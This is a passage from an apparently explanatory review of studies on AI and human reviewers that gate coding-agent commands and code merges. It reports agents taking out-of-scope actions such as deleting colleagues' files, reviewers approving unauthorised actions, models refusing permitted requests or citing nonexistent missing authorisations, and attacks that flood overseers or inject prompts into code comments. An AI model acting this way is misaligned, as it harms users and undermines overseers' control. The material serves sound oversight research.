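The scope statements had an even larger effect on the agents. When the 128 operations tasks were rerun with these statements on all three products, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The reruns therefore can't show how well the reviewers catch such actions, but they do suggest that telling the agent its limits is at least as valuable as telling the reviewer. Although Qwen Code's agent stayed in scope, only 49% of its tasks ended in the correct state, partly because its reviewer denied attempts to write to memory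 files and the agent left tasks unfinished.

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) found a similar effect for rules about harm, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. Most of the models he tested were decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight leading models detected 85% to 90% of hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, detection rose on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and false alarms fell on 21. Three strong models largely kept the gains when he described the same boundaries in ordinary prose, so for them the added information probably mattered more than its format.

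Both studies tested reviewers under favourable conditions, because the reviewers received information drawn from the standard used to grade them. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the reference answers, and Beno based his examples on the rulebook that governed his labels. A real user would write a less complete statement, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken ones. Beno's test cases were also synthetic, and he works for Agent Approve, which is building a gate of this kind.

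### Can a reviewer be wrong about a rule nobody told it?

These approvals were arguably not mistakes, since a careful colleague asked to delete stale files for a range of tickets might have deleted the other person's files too. On this view, the 93% reflects hidden criteria more than Codex's judgement. Yang and colleagues accept part of this point and recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate also state which limits the requests contained.

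The objection is a reasonable defence of the model's reading ability for up to 132 of the 143 actions, but a weaker defence of the approval itself. The other person's files are lost whether or not the reviewer knew the rule, and the user handed over the decision to prevent that loss.

Even without knowing the ownership rule, the reviewer could also have noticed that the request didn't say whose files it covered. It could then have blocked the action so that someone would ask the user. Agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of cases when requests named their targets. When requests gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each did so in 31% of cases, and Codex in 75%.

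Codex and Claude Code both let the agent ask the user. After a denial, OpenAI's Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer approach or to stop and ask the user. Claude Code's agent has a tool for asking the user questions, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves the use of that tool.

Agents vary a great deal in how often they ask the user a question. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 operations tasks with no gate in place, each worded in 32 ways that ranged from fully specified to vague. Across five combinations of model and agent software, the share of runs that ended with a question to the user ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with the Codex software and 10.5% with OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier.

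Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but many guessed anyway. When they acted on a request that named its target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, this fell to 8.6%. The potential damage made almost no difference to whether they acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when the consequences were contained and in 64.0% when a mistake would spread to shared systems. Agents therefore can't be relied on to ask before acting, and a reviewer that blocks destructive actions when the target is unclear would be useful.

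Asking the user seems to help. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, since agents cautious enough to ask may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user was also always available and never expanded the agent's permission, which makes asking look easier than it often is.

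Blocking an action to ask the user a question interrupts people more often. Even with the vaguest group of requests, Claude Code's agent proposed nothing out of scope about two thirds of the time, so many of the questions would have prevented no harm. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often a reviewer would need to ask. If nobody is there to answer, that part of the work stops until someone returns.

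For unattended work, the user has to write the limits down beforehand. Claude Code's settings let an organisation describe its trusted repositories, storage and internal services in ordinary prose. These entries help the reviewer decide whether data is leaving the company, but they don't settle whether "old branches" includes a colleague's. The user can settle that by adding a rule such as "only delete branches that I created" to CLAUDE.md, which both the agent and the reviewer will read.

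### Codex approved actions it had rated poorly authorised

When the scope was stated, 26 misses remained across the three products, counting Codex's first run. In six of them, the reviewer lacked information that appeared only in tool outputs, such as who owned the job behind an identifier. Another three involved commands that changed nothing. The researchers could not explain ten of Codex's misses because the full reasoning was not saved. In the remaining seven, six of them from Codex, the reviewer approved the action because the risk looked low or the effects looked reversible.

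Codex's two ratings, for authorisation and risk, show how this happens. In the second run with scope statements, its reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of these approvals mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small in scale.

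In these 16 approvals, the reviewer correctly recognised that the user had not permitted the action, then decided on the basis of harm. This is consistent with OpenAI's published rule, which requires user authorisation only for high-risk actions. The approvals are wrong if they are supposed to certify that the user permitted the action, but some of them may be right if they only need to certify that it would cause no serious harm.

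The rule about moderate risk does not explain Codex's high miss rate on the original requests. The reviewer rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorised and approved all 74. It approved only three that it had rated low on authorisation. In most of the misses, the reviewer read too much permission into a vague request, and the rule became important only when the scope was clear.

### The same action with different authority behind it

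Models also make the opposite mistake, refusing actions that the user has the right to request. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, the user asks an agent to read a memo and complete its action items, one of which is to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo, request and file are identical in both scenarios, but the system labels the memo's author differently. The agent should send the list if the author is labeled as a verified colleague, and refuse if the author is labeled as an outsider whose identity the system could not verify. Other pairs keep the author the same and change what the user's session has permission to do.

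A model passes a pair only if it acts in one half and refuses in the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Without the labels or a list of permissions, the two halves look the same to the model. In this condition, ten models passed an average of 5.8% of pairs, which reflects random variation in their answers, and acted in both halves of 55.2%.

With both kinds of information, the models passed 49.3%. They refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but the share of authorised requests they completed stayed between 61% and 63%. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of the failures on authorised requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning any evidence about authorisation. In another 12%, its response stated that an authorisation was missing, although the system had not indicated this.

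A sensitive request is a reason to check who is asking, but these scenarios already provided that information. Codex approved some unpermitted actions because they looked fairly harmless, while these models refused permitted ones because they looked dangerous. An automatic check that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised the pass rate only to 62.9%, because such a check can't make a model carry out a request that the model has refused. The tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

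SudoBench tests models that decide for themselves whether to act. *Same Action, Different Justification* applies the same idea to separate judges, using pairs of cases in which the action is the same but only one case was authorised. Three models judged each action from the tool's name, target and parameters. They could tell the paired cases apart when the user's intent was visible, but almost never when the cases differed in the permission one agent had passed to another, or in whether the chain of instructions could be verified. When the problem was in the chain, most of their errors were wrong approvals.

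Under the test's assumptions, a gate could tell apart the two members of every type of pair if it also received trusted records of where the request began and what scope each agent had passed on. Such records could help a reviewer inside a subagent, where the main agent's instruction stands in for the user's. They show that a request came through an authorised chain, but such a request can still contain false or harmful content.

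## Code review, where no comment counts as approval

The reviewer at a tool-call gate says yes or no to one command. A code reviewer usually has the more open-ended job of reading a proposed change and listing what is wrong with it. The list may be empty because the reviewer looked in the wrong place or hardly looked at all, but people tend to assume an empty list means the change is fine.

A fault in the script that deletes old branches every night could be a pattern that matches too many names, a date comparison that breaks in January, or a setting in another file that points the script at the wrong server. The script may also have no fault, so the reviewer has no obvious point at which to stop searching.

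Some AI reviewers approve code without reasoning about it first. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review the same 90 patches (proposed code changes) at three effort settings. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 18 patches without reasoning first, and six of those approvals were wrong. Across all three models, every review that skipped the reasoning ended in a pass.

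### Advisory reviews and reviews that permit a merge

An advisory review gives comments to a person, who decides whether to merge. Other reviews permit a merge without a person having to look at the change, because the reviewer's approval satisfies the project's rules.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a group of agents that search a pull request for bugs and rank what they find, but leave approval to people. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, the findings don't block a merge by default. A team can add a check that blocks the merge if there are too many serious findings, and a review that finds nothing then passes that check automatically.

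GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced explicit approvals in September. Every review now includes Copilot's assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which has no effect on its own. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot's approval counts toward the number of approvals the project requires. The administrator can limit this to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

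Most pull requests by AI agents on GitHub get no AI review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million such pull requests and found an AI review on 8.8% of them, usually by the same product that wrote the code. The data do not show whether a person also reviewed the changes.

Even a rule that requires a second person's approval may not guarantee that a second person reviews the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 263 merges at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Each had an approval from an account other than the author's, as the rules required. In 71 cases, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, and no record shows which. The platform also counted approvals regardless of what reviewers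 wrote with them. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a fix came first, and both were merged without it.

### What OpenAI reports about its reviewer

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. OpenAI's reviewer can also search the whole repository and run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 this access helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

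As of December 2025, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by its own underlying model. The rates are evidence that the comments are useful, but they don't show whether the reviewer missed bugs in the 64% of Codex pull requests that got no comment. If the reviewer began to miss more bugs while its remaining comments stayed as good, the response rate would not change.

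OpenAI also tested how the reviewer's thinking budget affects how many bugs it finds, using bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small budget, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs, but as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A team that reduces the budget would therefore lose more recall on code its agents write than on code people write. The test can't show how many bugs both reviewers missed, since it includes only bugs already found.

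Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is only one layer of defence. They also say that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after merging, but give no figures.

Like the gates on tool calls, the code reviewer works better with written rules. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming an internal message, which looks like routine cleanup but breaks another program that listens for the old name. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer made 58.3% of the required findings without written rules and 98% with them. Srikanth still describes the reviewer as "an additional reviewer" and leaves enforcement to tests and required approvals.

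### How many defects get through

Five studies from 2026 measured miss rates on work with known faults. Shen and colleagues used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but stronger tests and a manual recheck showed that 55 were wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used short Python programs that passed the tests visible to the model that wrote them but failed hidden ones. The auditor came from a different company than that model.

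Two other teams took real bugs from the history of software projects and tested whether a reviewer would have caught them in the pull request that introduced them. Yang, He and colleagues built 1,000 such tasks from public projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), and Pereira, Sinha and colleagues built 174 for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026). In a fifth study, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Chen had a model check finished customer-service tasks, which is similar to code review because the checker accepts or rejects completed work.

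| Reviewer | Bad items | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort (Shen and colleagues) | 55 wrong patches | 45% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings (Dong) | 110 defective programs | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5, top five comments (Yang, He and colleagues) | 1,000 changes with a known bug | 28% | Not measured |
| Best systems tested (Pereira and colleagues) | 174 changes with a known bug | About 67% | Not measured |
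| The agent's own model as checker (Zhang, Xu and Chen) | 137 failed tasks | 39% | 17% |

The rates vary because the reviewers, the bugs and the definitions of a catch all differ, but none of the reviewers came close to catching everything. About one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong, so 83.3% would be correct with no reviewer. Shen and colleagues calculate that 91.2% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort would be correct, so about one in eleven would still be wrong. Going from low to high effort cut Opus's miss rate from 67% to 45% and raised the average cost of a review from about 4 cents to 12.

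Some of these misses may not be the reviewer's fault. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that checked the labels judged that the original bug report did not ask for the behaviour the failing test demands. Dong found something similar. Of 57 defective programs that no auditor in the first three model families flagged, two model raters thought that the specification left the disputed behaviour open in 44. (The lead author of the Django study also works for a company that makes a review gate.)

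The 28% is the most encouraging figure, and models have improved quickly. The best model released by February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs with its top five comments, and the best by July caught 71.9%. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, so it adds something to human review. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the project.

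However, every change in this benchmark contains a bug, so the results do not show how often the reviewer would object to correct code. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change. If it comments as often on good changes, a gate that treated any comment as a rejection would block nearly all of them, and the team would have to decide which comments should block a change.

A reviewer's decision about whether a finding should block approval can matter as much as its ability to spot bugs. Dong's auditors label each finding as blocking or advisory. One auditor, a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs, blocked only about 4% of the defective programs in eight readings. It commented on 59% of them, but also on 34% of the correct ones.

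A reviewer that writes useful comments can still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. They conclude that review agents should assist people and not gate merges. They tested older models than Yang, He and colleagues did, so the detection rates are probably out of date, but a team that judges its reviewer by the quality of its comments could still overlook how many bugs it misses.

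The customer-service checker rejected 83 of 137 failed tasks and 16 of 92 correct ones, although it saw at most the last eight messages and could not look at the database. Its rejections came after the agent had acted, so a wrong refund would already have gone out. Code review avoids this problem because a rejected pull request is not merged.

### Companies that merge without a person

Meta and Vercel both let some code changes merge on a model's approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them by May 2026. Most AI-written changes must first pass fixed rules, which exclude certain sensitive code, and then a model that predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. A language model then reads the code. It can approve the change only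 if it places every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. RADAR therefore requires a positive reason to approve a change, which is a stricter standard than finding nothing wrong.

RADAR-reviewed changes were later reverted (undone) at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Most of that gap could come from selection, since RADAR is designed to pick the changes least likely to cause trouble. Meta also calculates both rates over everything RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 changes it did not merge. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that engineers may fix a fault without reverting the change or filing an incident report.

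Vercel, which hosts websites, merges 58% of the pull requests in its largest repository without human review. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a model that labels each change high or low risk. Changes to payments, logins or security count as high risk and go to a person. The model doesn't search for bugs, and it labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk.

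None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with two of 513 that people reviewed. There were too few reverts to show that skipping review is safer, but human review of these changes seems to have prevented few reverts. More than half of the earlier human approvals had no comment. During the trial, one rollback followed an incident, and it involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

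Reverts reveal only the bugs that someone notices and fixes by undoing the change. Later bug fixes are also hard to use as a measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one large company, found that developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week. They were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. The study could not link fixes to the files that needed them, and it describes the result as only suggestive.

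### Should a model replace the human reviewer?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most code changes. He says they are poor at finding deep logical bugs and cannot keep up with the amount of code that agents produce, so their reviews become a formality. An agent can read the full history of the code, run the tests and propose a fix at any hour. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

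Human reviewers are a weak baseline. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the commits they approved. That rate is in the same range as the machine miss rates above, although the bugs were different.

Monperrus also raises several objections. A person who is unsure will usually say so, while a model "may silently produce an approval". He suggests requiring agreement among several independent agents and training reviewers to admit when they don't know. Code comments can carry prompt injections aimed at the reviewer, a problem he says nobody has fully solved. And if an automatically approved change does harm, it may be unclear who is accountable.

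His evidence that agents are capable enough relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs and existing tests determine whether they succeeded. Shen and colleagues report that 18.6% of the patches that passed on the human-checked version of that benchmark fail stronger tests. The scores thus count as successes many of the plausible but wrong patches that a reviewer is supposed to catch.

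Replacing human reviewers with agents also loses what people do better. Yang, He and colleagues found that humans were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Letting a model decide loses little for small, low-risk changes that people approve without comment. The case for it is much weaker where one missed bug could do serious damage, because even the best reviewers miss a substantial share of bugs.

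### What running tests adds to reading the code

A reviewer that reads code has to predict what the code will do, while a test shows what it did in a particular case. Agents don't run code often, even when they can. In the tests by Yang, He and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Both spent most of their turns reading and searching. Agents sometimes believed a misleading comment or description that running the code might have exposed.

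But a test covers only the cases that someone thought to include, which is how the 55 wrong Django patches passed. For the nightly script, a test on made-up branches could show that the pattern deletes the right names, but not whether a colleague still needs one of the real branches. Tests can also be too strict. Shen and colleagues relabelled seven patches as correct because the failing test required a detail, such as the exact wording of a message, that was not in the bug report.

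Reading can catch some errors that automatic checks cannot. In another of Dong's experiments, a program checked whether each number in a scientific report matched the results file and the log it came from. It flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

A passing test is also weak evidence if it passed by chance or on a different version of the code. At Bashi AI, one engineer found a test that had passed in the official run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. On another occasion, a merge script read a summary status instead of the required test's result and recorded four merges as passing. The test had failed for three of them and had not started for the fourth. The script now checks the required test's result for the exact version it is about to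 merge.

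## Rubber-stamping, in people and in models

A rubber-stamping reviewer approves good and bad actions at nearly the same rate, so its approval tells the user nothing about an action.

A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because nearly all the actions may be fine. An occasional wrong approval does not prove it either, since a reviewer that blocks most bad actions and few good ones must be responding to what it reads.

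An approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully a reviewer checks actions. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of its permission requests in a sample week. When Amazon staff tried a model reviewer instead, it approved roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The rates could be this close whether the users and the model were equally careful or one read every command and the other read none.

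### A score for telling good actions from bad

Youden's index can serve as a discrimination score. It equals the share of bad actions the reviewer blocks minus the share of good actions it blocks. A reviewer that ignores the action and blocks at random 10% of the time blocks 10% of the bad actions and 10% of the good ones, so it scores 0. A negative score means that the reviewer blocked good actions more often than bad ones. A reviewer that blocked everything would also score 0, so identifying a rubber stamp requires both a score near 0 and a high approval rate.

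*Shall We Approve?* paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe twin that had the same files, request and command. The twins differed only in the code inside the tool that the command runs. TS-Guard, a model trained to judge the risk of tool calls, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins, for a score of exactly 0. Another safety model, Qwen3Guard, blocked nothing in either group.

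These models had no way to do better, because the text they read was the same in both cases. Even a careful reviewer can end up as a rubber stamp this way. Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious would not have helped. The researchers' reviewer, working from the full conversation, blocked more of the harmful commands but also 61.8% of the safe twins. The same reviewer blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the twins, a score of 0.83, when the gate ran each command provisionally and showed it the effects.

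Something similar happened when Yang and colleagues tested three coding products. Most of the requests left out the rule that made an action out of scope. Claude Code's score on the original requests was 1 − 0.54 − 0.37, or about 0.09.

| | Score, original request | Score, scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Codex | −0.03 | 0.71 and 0.77 (two runs) |
| Qwen Code | −0.11 | 0.78 |

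None of the three original scores differs significantly from 0 (all p ≥ 0.32). When Claude Code's reviewer judged the same actions again, its score went from 0.09 to −0.09.

Of the three, only Codex's reviewer looks much like a rubber stamp. It approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions and 90% of the authorised ones. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% and 63% respectively, which is closer to guessing. Once the scope was stated, all three reviewers' decisions clearly depended on what the action was.

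### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

People have the same problem, and Anthropic has measured it in the largest experiment so far. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study, approving its commands as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

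The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

Those counts also show that a second look by the same testers would have added little. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

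Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts caught it about 5% of the time, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it may not be the whole cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click fastest may also get through the most prompts.

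The testers' discrimination score can't be calculated because Anthropic does not report how often they refused ordinary commands. Claude Code users in general reject 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused ordinary commands at that rate, they would score about 0.14 early in a session and about 0.02 after 50 prompts, which would mean they were approving commands almost regardless of content.

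The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the vendor it hired ran the test. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command and knew less about what a normal one would look like. A developer might well catch a command aimed at her own database. On the other hand, the testers could have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also does not say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials are weaker evidence for the 89% than they appear.

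The commands were also unambiguous, which suits a model reviewer. If auto mode wrongly blocked ordinary commands at its usual rate of 0.4%, it would score almost 0.89 on these commands, compared with roughly 0 on the ambiguous tasks. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that a model is better than a distracted person at spotting obvious danger, but little evidence about which of them would notice that "old branches" might include a colleague's branches.

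### Evidence from real use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. It suspects that many users click without reading, and cites as evidence that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast is suggestive, but the decisions are very different. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, while most single commands are harmless and should be approved. The experiment makes the 97% look more like reflex.

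Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. There was a gap between the two modes at every level of severity.

This evidence comes from real work, but it is a weaker comparison of reviewers than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. In manual mode, a user's broad permission rules stay in force, so some harmful actions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

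Many users deal with fatigue by turning the prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have bypassed permissions entirely or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. At Amazon, 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, because it showed a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do to the files.

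### What developers say they do

Two independent surveys from autumn 2026 asked developers how they handle permission requests. In one of them, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

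About three quarters of these developers said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected requests. If they do, a dangerous command should stand out to them, yet Anthropic's testers mostly missed one. Although the two groups aren't the same, people probably overestimate how carefully they read.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

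Reviewing code carefully did not seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the actions their agents requested, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards.

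People who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives little reason to think warnings would fix the problem.

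Developers who inspect diffs, however, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the experiment with safe twins, where a model reviewer also improved greatly once it could see the effects of actions.

Working with agents may not be what makes code reviewers lax. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents.

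### When people do respond to what they read

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks needed and seven that went beyond them. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unneeded ones and let 94.1% of the needed ones run, a score of about 0.54. They took about eight seconds per action.

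Their answers clearly depended on the content of the prompt. In this group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. There were few prompts, and each described the action in plain words, including the recipient and any amount of money. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention.

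Some of the approvals counted as misses in this study may not have been mistakes. A user who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, and her approval authorises the purchase. A model reviewer can't grant permission, so it has to judge whether the user already has. But not every approval was a considered change of mind. In another group, participants approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

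That group had set standing rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. It still approved two thirds of the unneeded actions it was asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Yan cautions that the groups did not see the same selection of prompts, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will read more carefully when they see fewer prompts.

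A third group had a model screen the actions first. The model referred all seven unneeded actions and three of the needed ones to participants. They approved 46% of the unneeded actions, so participants, rather than the model, made every wrong approval in this group.

Expecting danger seems to matter as well. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. They missed only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive ones, whereas Anthropic's unsuspecting testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The people and the commands were different, but the size of the gap suggests that many people could recognise a dangerous command if they were looking for one.

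Suspicion also led players to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Even suspicious players struggled when they couldn't tell from a familiar command what it would do. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the game's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

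### Spending a person's attention

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked through this idea in a simulation. A guard scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person, who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews and then gets worse. After *ℓ* reviews, the chance that the person judges a dangerous action correctly is:

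r(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With *C* set to 25, the person's reliability starts to fall after 25 reviews and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan ran 125 mostly difficult actions through the model. When the guard sent every action to the person, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of all actions, because the person was less tired when reviewing them.

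An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When 50 harmless actions came before the malicious one, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, but never against a guard that sent 26%.

Turan states that these results follow from the assumed curve, not from observations of people. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the idea that vigilance declines, but it also shows that the curve starts much too high. Those testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers.

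Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given its experiment, that advice makes sense only if people review those changes more carefully than its testers reviewed an ordinary prompt. People might be more careful if they were rarely interrupted. Kiro's reviewer checks about 30% of all actions and sends about 2% of those to the user, so fewer than one in 100 actions should produce a prompt, apart from those that the user's own rules reserve. Before the change, about 16 in 100 did. Giri and Raina do not report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

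## Why reviewers lean toward yes

A reviewer that can tell good actions from bad ones still needs a rule for the actions it is unsure about, and that rule may favour approval. Youden's index doesn't measure this bias. The index is 0.5 both for a lenient reviewer that approves half of the bad actions and all of the good ones, and for a strict reviewer that blocks all of the bad actions and half of the good ones.

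A reviewer may lean toward yes because of the threshold the developer sets, tendencies the model acquired in training, or problems experienced by the people running the gate. A developer can change the threshold by rewriting an instruction, but the model's tendencies are harder to change. The problems people experience also influence where developers set the threshold.

### How likely must harm be before a gate should block?

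Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *C* the cost of a wrong block and *L* the loss from a wrong approval, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. Blocking the action then costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and approving it costs *pL*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

block when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wrong approval does 200 times as much damage as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the gate should block even an action that is 99% likely to be fine. If whoever sets the threshold counts only a tenth of the damage from a wrong approval, the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the gate approves actions with a risk between 0.5% and 4.8% that it should block. For example, if there is a 4% chance that deleting the old branches destroys a colleague's work, this gate would approve the command, even though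 the expected damage is 8*C* from approving it and 0.96*C* from blocking it.

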